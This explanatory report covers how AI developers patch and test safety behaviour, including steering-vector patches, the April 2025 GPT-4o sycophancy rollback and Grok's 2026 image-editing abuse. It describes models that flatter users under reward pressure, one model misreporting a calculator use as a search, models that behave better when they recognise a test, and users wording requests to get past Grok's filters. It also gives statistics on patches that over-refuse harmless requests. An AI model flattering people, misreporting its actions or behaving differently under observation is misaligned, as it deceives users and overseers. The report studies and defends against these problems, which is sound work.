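| None | Never | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AST | On every prompt, with the same strength | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | Only when the activations match a chosen pattern | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| AdaSteer | More strongly when the prompt seems harmful | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
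| AlphaSteer | With learned limits meant to protect ordinary use | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |

CAST barely changed MMLU scores, but it raised refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from about 3% to 29%. Testing with MMLU alone would have missed this increase because few of its exam questions resemble a request for a weapon.

Developers need to test both harmless neighbours and general ability, because a patch can preserve one and damage the other. On Mistral 7B, AdaSteer still answered 96% of the harmless neighbours, but MMLU accuracy dropped by almost 12 points. AlphaSteer on a small Qwen model had the best combined result on harmful prompts and harmless neighbours. It refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, but MMLU accuracy fell by about five points. A fairly selective patch is therefore possible, but none of the four methods was reliably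 selective across models.

Arif's refusal patch would be a good candidate for this test. Its perfect score on harmful requests could mean that the repair is precise or that the model refuses nearly everything. Testing ten similar but harmless requests for each failure would show which explanation is right.

### What a new release can repair

All these patches make a model less likely to use something it has learned. In a new release, the developer can prevent the model from learning it by removing training data or changing what the training rewards. The developer can also give the model better judgement about borderline requests, which 50 vectors probably can't do.

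Stability AI used this option for version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022. The company trained a new model on data from which it had filtered sexual images. No prefix or steering vector could have suppressed sexual images as thoroughly. But the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew people badly. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1 two weeks later.

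Text models can get worse in similar ways. In Sheng and Lu's study, updated models failed questions that their earlier versions had answered. A new release can also lack the repair because its training started too early, which is how GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin habit.

Patching a model appears to take far less computing than training a new one, though outsiders can't be sure because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what it takes to train their main models. Meta has published a figure for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which can be compared with Arif and colleagues' figures for the same model. The comparison is rough because the chips differ.

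| Work on Llama 2 7B | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Initial training by Meta | 184,320 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning to make the safer reference | About 96 GPU-hours |
| Training the prefix | About 1.7 GPU-hours |

A thousand chips would need about eight days for the initial training, before any safety training or testing. The prefix itself takes 1.7 GPU-hours, but it requires a reference, and a vendor who has to make one first needs about 98 GPU-hours in total. The prefix does save compute when a safer model already exists or when one reference serves many old models.

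The largest developers now release major versions more often than the once or twice a year that Arif and colleagues assume. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was in use by July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. For people who use a model through its developer's service, a retrained classifier can cover a two-month gap between releases, whereas a model patch adds a risk of side effects. The case for prefixes is stronger for companies that run an older model themselves and have built products on it, since switching to a new version means testing everything again.

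None of these studies ran the same regression tests on a patch and a new release that fixed the same fault. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect a patch to change less of a model's other behavior than a new release would, but Aya's five-point loss on MMLU shows that a small patch can still lower performance on other tasks.

### Weights that anyone can download

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer a fix but can't make anyone install it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest example. The company Runway published it in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The usual software for running it included a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off by changing a line or two of code.

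In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, linked to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. LAION, the non-profit that maintains the collection, published a cleaned version at the end of August 2024. The cleaned version helped people training new models but did not change the existing model.

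Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in the same week. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and people had downloaded it millions of times and built many other models on it. The removal broke software that fetched the model from Runway's page, but it didn't affect copies people already had. Another Hugging Face account soon mirrored the deleted page. Version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, had been available since 2022, but many users had kept the older model because they preferred its pictures.

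A model patch would have had the same problem. A user can delete a prefix as easily as a filter. A change to the weights is harder to undo, but anyone with the old weights can keep using them, and anyone with the new weights can train the refusals away. TRACE can restore refusals lost in training only because the company keeps the weights on its own servers and adds the patch after the customer's training.

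Publishing a patch can help attackers, because a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse more when added will usually make it refuse less when subtracted. *Safety Direction Adapter* therefore proposes reviewing its patches for potential misuse before release.

Patches for downloadable models are still useful to people who want them, such as a hospital that has found a backdoor in its fine-tuned model. They are also easier to check than any change to a hosted service, because an outsider can run the model with and without the patch on the same prompts, as often as necessary, and doesn't need to have saved the old answers.

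## GPT-4o, April 2025: an update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

A company that hosts its own model can reverse a bad change for every user at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused the model to flatter users. The problem came from the update itself rather than from misuse, but the case is relevant to safety patches because they can go wrong in the same way, and OpenAI published an unusually full account of how the change got through testing. The account appeared in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

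The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

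### How training came to favour flattery

In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users.

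The April update combined several changes, including changes to how feedback was used, to memory and to how recent the data was. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose there are only two signals, and w is the weight of the main one:

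reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × feedback score

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward gives weight w to the main signal and 1 − w to feedback. At w = 0.8, the honest answer earns 0.66 and the flattering one 0.50. Lowering w to 0.65 narrows the gap, but the honest answer still leads by 0.63 to 0.58. A second change of the same size lowers w to 0.50, and the flattering answer then leads by 0.65 to 0.60. An engineer who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong, because the honest answer would still have scored higher.

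OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post gives results from removing the changes one at a time. The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the version before this update also flattered people.

### What the tests measured

Results on the fixed test sets, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did those from the A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful, and one that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

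An A/B test of this kind was unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured whether people approved of the model's answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers people approve of. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm done by malicious users, and this model was flattering ordinary ones.

Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also try out each candidate by hand, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model slightly off and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team told them the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their account is right, the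 company's testers found the problem and its managers overruled them. By both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the user numbers were good.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy score would have given the testers' impression more weight against the A/B results.

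### Two remedies in three days

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change came about two days after the rollout finished, and the rollback was complete about four days after it finished.

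OpenAI did not publish the prompt, but a well-known jailbreaker extracted its text before and after the change, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the two versions. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The comparison seemed to show that the old phrase had caused the problem, but OpenAI later said it had not, so outsiders can misunderstand what a prompt patch repairs even when they can read it.

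The prompt change was quick but only a partial fix. OpenAI said the change removed much of the harm but gave no measurement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. The rollback removed the whole April update, including any improvements.

Withdrawing the update did not remove the sycophancy completely. OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

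That choice may have harmed users. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The newspaper did not trace these cases to particular versions, and some began before the April update.

OpenAI made a fuller repair in GPT-5, released on August 7, more than three months after the rollback. It graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of difficult conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A model trained against one grader may learn what that grader penalizes, so an independent check is more important here than usual.

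*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) made such a check by having another model play a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions in 20-turn conversations. Research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o's replies scored three times as high as GPT-5's for harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions, but GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per reply. These results support the direction of OpenAI's figures, though the sample was small, at 14 conversations per condition, and the graders agreed only moderately.

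Many users disliked the repair and complained that GPT-5 was cold. By October 2025, Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits had helped HH win in April.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes add a test phase for volunteers, build sycophancy tests into the release process, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

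The testing part is the easiest to confirm. GPT-5's system card included sycophancy scores. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and published a comparison with the August 15 version on new test sets for sensitive conversations. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November, OpenAI included delusions, mania and emotional reliance in its standard pre-release review.

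It is harder to tell whether OpenAI uses the new power to block a launch, because the public normally never learns of a candidate that fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) does report some bad results. On a set of difficult prompts, the share of acceptable answers about gore fell from 86.7% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 70.3%, and the share for sexual content fell from 85.7% to 80.6%. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, with an additional safeguard against graphic erotic content and further restrictions on gore and sexual content for users it believes may be under 18. It had run the tests without such safeguards, on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, so users would see failures far less often than in the tests.

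Comparing each model only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. In the same table, the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 92.4% to 90.8%, then 84.5%, then 81.0% over four versions. The last drop was too small to count as significant, but the total decline was more than 11 points. Sangfor's rule for classifier updates would allow the same gradual decline. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

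### Replaying old conversations

Since 2025, OpenAI has also developed a more general check called Deployment Simulation. It samples recent conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the candidate model write the next answer. Automated graders count the bad answers, and another program looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to see how well the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

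*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half after a release. The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts did so in 7. Models also have difficulty recognising replayed conversations as tests, which is useful because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all traditional test tasks.

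The forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 behaviours tracked in that model, the method did no better on average than assuming no change, though it was most useful where rates changed a lot.

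HH flattered people often, so replaying conversations with it would probably have produced many examples. To catch it, someone would still have had to write a grader for sycophancy, or the automated search would have had to recognise sycophancy as a problem. The method also covers only one answer at a time, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts its limit at behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A jailbreak that three people know about will not appear in such a sample, so a developer has to test for it directly.

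Developers have better access to recent conversations than outsiders do, but outsiders can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still low enough to spot large changes.

### A regression suite for a safety patch

A regression suite is a fixed set of regression tests that a developer runs on every candidate. OpenAI's suite missed the fault in April 2025, so the choice of tests matters as much as running them. The GPT-4o case and the experiments on filters and model patches suggest that a suite for safety patches should have seven parts.

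| Part | What to run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attack | The original prompts, several times each | The patch does not work at all, or works only sometimes |
| Variants | Paraphrases, other harmful goals, other styles, and an attacker who adapts | The patch has learned the wording and not the method |
| Earlier attacks | Every attack that a past patch was supposed to stop | The new patch has undone an old one |
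| Harmless neighbours | Legitimate requests that resemble the attack in topic, wording or structure | The patch blocks too much |
| General ability | Broad tests of knowledge, coding and writing, plus tests of honesty and tone | The patch has damaged something unrelated |
| Long conversations | Simulated exchanges of 20 turns or more | The safeguard weakens as the conversation goes on |
| Other languages | The attacks and the harmless requests in each major language the service supports | The patch works mainly in English |

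The developer should keep some of the variants out of the patch's training data. The list of earlier attacks grows with each new fix. When it gets too long to run in full during an emergency, the developer can run a random sample before release and the rest afterwards.

Prompt changes need the full set of general ability tests, while a filter patch can use a shorter set because it doesn't change the model's own answers. For example, the 100-word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt passed weeks of narrower tests before a broader one showed that it had hurt performance.

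Long conversations need their own tests because short ones are a poor guide to how a model will behave in them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, or these topics may keep people talking, and logs from 19 selected users are not enough to tell which. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

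An average over the whole conversation can hide the problem. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation got worse. Testers should therefore record results turn by turn. OpenAI now runs tests in which a simulated user responds to the model, and it grades every answer in them. In its standard tests, it grades only the last answer.

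Automated tests cover only problems that somebody thought of. Testing should therefore end with a few experienced people using the patched system for a day, and at least one of them should have the authority to stop the release. OpenAI had such testers in April 2025, but it gave more weight to favorable metrics than to their doubts and released the update.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose a patched system resists 300 attacks out of 300. If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

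p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300 this gives about 1%, at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% takes some 3,000 failed attacks.

The weak assumption is that the attempts are independent. If a tester wrote 10 attacks and had a program produce 30 near copies of each, a filter may well block all the copies of an attack or none of them. In the worst case, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. The result also applies only to attacks like those tested, not to new kinds of attack.

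False positives usually take more requests, because the developer is looking for a small rise in a number that is already small. Take a filter that wrongly blocked p₁ = 1.0% of harmless requests before a patch and blocks p₂ = 1.5% afterwards. The number of requests needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 7,700

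The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real, at 80%. A team that tries 500 harmless requests on each version and finds no significant difference learns very little. Anthropic gave no figure for Fable 5's extra false positives, but reliably detecting a rise of half a percentage point would have required a test of this size.

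The calculation assumes that each version gets different requests. Testing both versions on the same requests is more efficient, because most requests get the same treatment from both and only the disagreements carry information. If b is the share of requests that only the new version blocks and c the share that only the old one blocks, the number needed is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

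If the new filter blocks everything the old one did plus another 0.5%, then b = 0.005 and c = 0, and about 1,600 requests are enough. If it also lets through some requests that the old one blocked, so that b = 0.007 and c = 0.002, the developer needs about 2,800. If the two filters' mistakes are independent, the method saves almost no requests, and the developer again needs about 7,700, although both filters can be tested on the same ones.

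The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 Instant. It gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, if the two kinds of disagreement were equally likely. When the new filter alone blocks eight requests and the old one alone blocks none, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds disagreements unrelated to the patch. Running the old version twice shows how many to expect.

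A suite with many tests will also raise false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer under time pressure may then start to explain away every bad result. It is better to decide beforehand which few measures can stop a release, and to rerun any other failed test on fresh requests.

The opposite mistake is to treat "not significant" as "no change". GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% on hateful content, down from 90.4% for its predecessor, but the drop was not statistically significant, possibly because the test was too small. It is safer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and release the patch only if the data rule out a larger one.

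### When the same model name behaves differently

Outsiders who run their own tests face another problem, because a model can change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such drift, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

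Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the test partly measured a change of format. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such answers as failures even if the code was correct. The study's first version also tested whether models could recognise prime numbers, but it asked only about primes. A model that switched its habitual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would have seemed to lose nearly all its ability. The format change still mattered, because software that expected plain code would have stopped working. A regression test should score format and content separately, and it should include questions with both possible answers.

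Kirgis and colleagues compared the GPT-5 results they obtained through the API in early October 2025 with another group's results on the same prompts from mid-August. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August and roughly the reverse in October, although its name had not changed. OpenAI's October 3 update to the default model may well explain the difference, since that name was supposed to track the version in ChatGPT. If so, the change was a deliberate patch that worked, but a researcher with only API access could not have known that.

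Their results also depended on how they accessed the model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. To learn whether a patch protects ordinary users, auditors therefore have to test the product those users have, even though copying messages by hand is slow. They should also record the date and exactly how they accessed the model with each saved answer.

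### Releasing in stages

Because no test suite catches every problem, developers often release a change to a small group first, then to larger ones, and monitor for problems at each step. OpenAI did try its April update on a small group in the A/B test, but then rolled it out to all users in about a day. It spent the next two days on monitoring that it should have done before the update reached everyone.

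A rollout stage has to be large enough to reveal a problem and long enough for the problem to develop. On a service with a million requests a day, 1% of traffic is 10,000 requests, enough to detect a rise in blocked requests from 1.0% to 1.5% within a day. Someone must then check a sample of the blocked requests, because the total does not show which were blocked by mistake. Flattery takes longer to detect, since people may enjoy it for a week before it annoys or harms them. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

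It also helps to change one thing at a time. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three separate changes to Claude Code, each of which affected different users on a different schedule. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling it from normal variation in feedback. One, a lower default for how long the model thinks before answering, stayed in place for more than a month.

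Rollback conditions work best if the developer writes them down before the release, when nobody has yet announced a success. The developer might decide to roll back if an old attack works again, if the share of harmless requests blocked rises by more than half a percentage point, or if expert testers object for a reason they can demonstrate. The developer should also name the version to restore and confirm that it passes the test suite. When OpenAI returned to GG, it restored a version in which a sycophancy test would also have found a fault.

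Safety patches complicate both staged release and rollback. During a staged release, everyone who has not yet received the patch can still use the jailbreak, and a rollback makes it available to all users again. For a severe attack, a developer may reasonably send the patch to everyone after a short test and finish the test suite afterwards, accepting some false positives in the meantime. For a minor attack, a week of gradual release does little harm. If a patch has to be withdrawn, a cruder safeguard can temporarily replace it, such as a stricter prompt or a block on the whole topic. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly used a new prompt to restrain the faulty model during the day that the rollback took.

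## Grok's image editing, 2026: changes made under legal pressure

Many people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), to edit photographs into sexualised images of real women and children. In January 2026, as regulators in several countries demanded explanations, the social network X, which xAI also owned, restricted the editing feature in steps rather than switching it off while it prepared a fix.

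### One request, one public image

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to someone's photograph, tag the account and ask for a change, and the edited picture would appear publicly in the same thread. A single public request was enough to make and publish a sexual fake of a real person. As Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, the maker previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else.

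xAI already took a loose approach to sexual content. Its image generator had offered a "spicy mode" for adult material since the summer of 2025, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of that year, writes Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

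X launched the editing feature on December 29, 2025. Interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). From then until January 8, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

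Conger and colleagues estimated in the New York Times that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find images of women in a set of 525,000 and another to find the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised and scaled that share up to all 4.6 million images in its 11-day period (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation). CCDH included images of men and children, and it counted swimwear as sexualised.

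CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could have a larger effect. Vergnolle's description of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse is too strong, because the true number could be lower and not every image CCDH counted would necessarily meet the legal definition. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or establish consent, so some of the three million images may show people who edited their own pictures. Even a large correction would leave a very large number of abusive images.

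### Sixteen days of changes

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). The main demands and changes came in this order.

| Date in 2026 | Demand | Change on X |
|---|---|---|
| By January 3 | Users complain in large numbers | The Grok account posts that a fix is under way |
| January 5 | Ofcom demands an explanation by January 9 | None |
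| January 8–9 | Ofcom's deadline arrives | Only paying users can generate or edit images through the account |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | None |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | The account stops editing real people into revealing clothing; X also announces blocks by country |

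*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the post in the first row as mentioning "lapses in safeguards". But the chatbot writes the account's replies, so the post is poor evidence that anyone at xAI had started work on a fix.

Limiting the feature to paying users was an account control, which changed who could use the feature but not what it could produce. The limit took effect three or four days after Ofcom's first contact and sharply reduced the number of images. Payment details also make an abuser easier to trace. But subscribers could still undress strangers in images, and the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Non-paying users reported that the app still produced sexualised images of women and children (eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After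 Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*).

On January 14, nine days after Ofcom's first contact and 16 days after the launch, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into clothing such as bikinis. X did not say what the measures were. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that they also applied to paying users. On January 15, the Grok app and website were still producing realistic nude images of real people, including in Britain, according to a running timeline by Futurism. The account, the app and the website probably all used the same image model. If so, X had not changed the model's weights. A filter on requests to the account or an added instruction would explain the difference.

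X also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. This is another access control, and a developer can add it quickly because it only has to check where the user is. It can also satisfy a national regulator such as Ofcom, which stated that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

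But a block of this kind depends on the exact wording of each country's law. Sharing a sexual deepfake was already a crime in Britain in January, but creating or requesting one became a crime only on February 6, so a block that matched the law exactly could have let users create them privately for another three weeks. The block also depends on where the user is, not where the victim is, so a user in a country without such a law could still make a fake of a woman in London.

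### What testers found afterwards

After the January 14 block, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. MediaNama, an Indian news site, found that the account still undressed women in photographs and that the limits worked inconsistently across paying accounts. These results resemble those of a filter trained on the exact wording of an attack.

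Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's private chatbot by uploading photographs and telling it that the people in them had not consented (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). The photographs were of the reporters themselves (Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*). In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In a second round it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests (Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*). With samples this small, the drop could well be chance. The other systems' refusals are more informative, because they show that blocking such plainly worded requests was technically possible.

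The largest test covers February 19 to March 27. Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, collected two million public conversations with the Grok account. They used an AI model to search about 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image for cases where the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643, of which about 1,500 remained after human annotation, or 3% of the conversations examined. The share never dropped to zero during the period, so the January changes had not fully stopped Grok from producing these images, even on the account they were written for.

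The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, because CCDH counted every sexualised image, while the Delft researchers counted only those that a user had requested of a real person. Abuse probably still fell by a large amount, since Conger and colleagues and Reuters both saw far fewer such images on the account.

Of the requests that still worked, about 42% asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity, 28% asked for a costume swap, and 15% asked for a change of material or transparency. Only 5% asked for swimwear, the example X had named in its announcement. The block may have worked best on swimwear, but this is a guess without the same breakdown for early January. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz (2026), whose audit of 43 incidents identified substitute words that users chose to get past the safeguards.

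### Removing an image or changing the generator

Authorities in the Grok case used both a duty to remove images once someone has made and posted them and a duty to change the generator, which is meant to prevent new ones. The two can look alike in news coverage.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline. The removal rule doesn't require a company to change the system that made the image. The Act's definition of intimate images covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably excludes many of the bikini pictures.

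A deadline would have helped some victims in January. Fortune (2026) reported that many said X had not answered their reports and the images stayed up. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on January 15, at least a week after Grok had posted them (Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*). Even after a post was gone, the image could remain available at its direct URL, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

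But removal could not have kept up with the generator. At CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 547,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. The victim also has to find the image first. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise EU rules for acting only after the harm and setting no fixed removal deadline. They note that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too.

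Malaysia's regulator had demanded stronger safeguards from X and xAI before it blocked Grok, and found their replies insufficient because they relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days in January. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised improvements. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. He relied on state laws against sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices.

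Britain and the European Union have laws that cover both removal and prevention.

| Law | Duty concerning the image | Duty concerning the system | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Take illegal content down swiftly | Assess the risk and take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering such content | Investigation of X open, no provisional finding by mid-October |
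| EU Digital Services Act | Act on reports of illegal content | Assess and reduce the risks of a major new function, with a report before launch | Investigation of X undecided |
| EU AI Act | None in the new ban | Do not offer a generator of such images without reasonable safeguards | In force since December 2 |

The British law only partly covers Grok's app and website. It applies mainly to content that users share with one another, which includes an image that the Grok account posts on X. If a chatbot creates the same image in a private conversation, the law generally covers it only if it is pornographic, and then mainly requires an age check. Ofcom (2026) explained in a February update that it therefore could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service created illegal images. X's fix likewise covered the public account but not the private services. Britain's data protection authority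 has begun a separate investigation of X and xAI that includes the safeguards built into Grok.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order X to take specific steps and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom narrowed the case on October 14 to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The announcement also disclosed a change to the age checks for pornography on X, which Ofcom noted had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) instead described the change as new restrictions on Grok.

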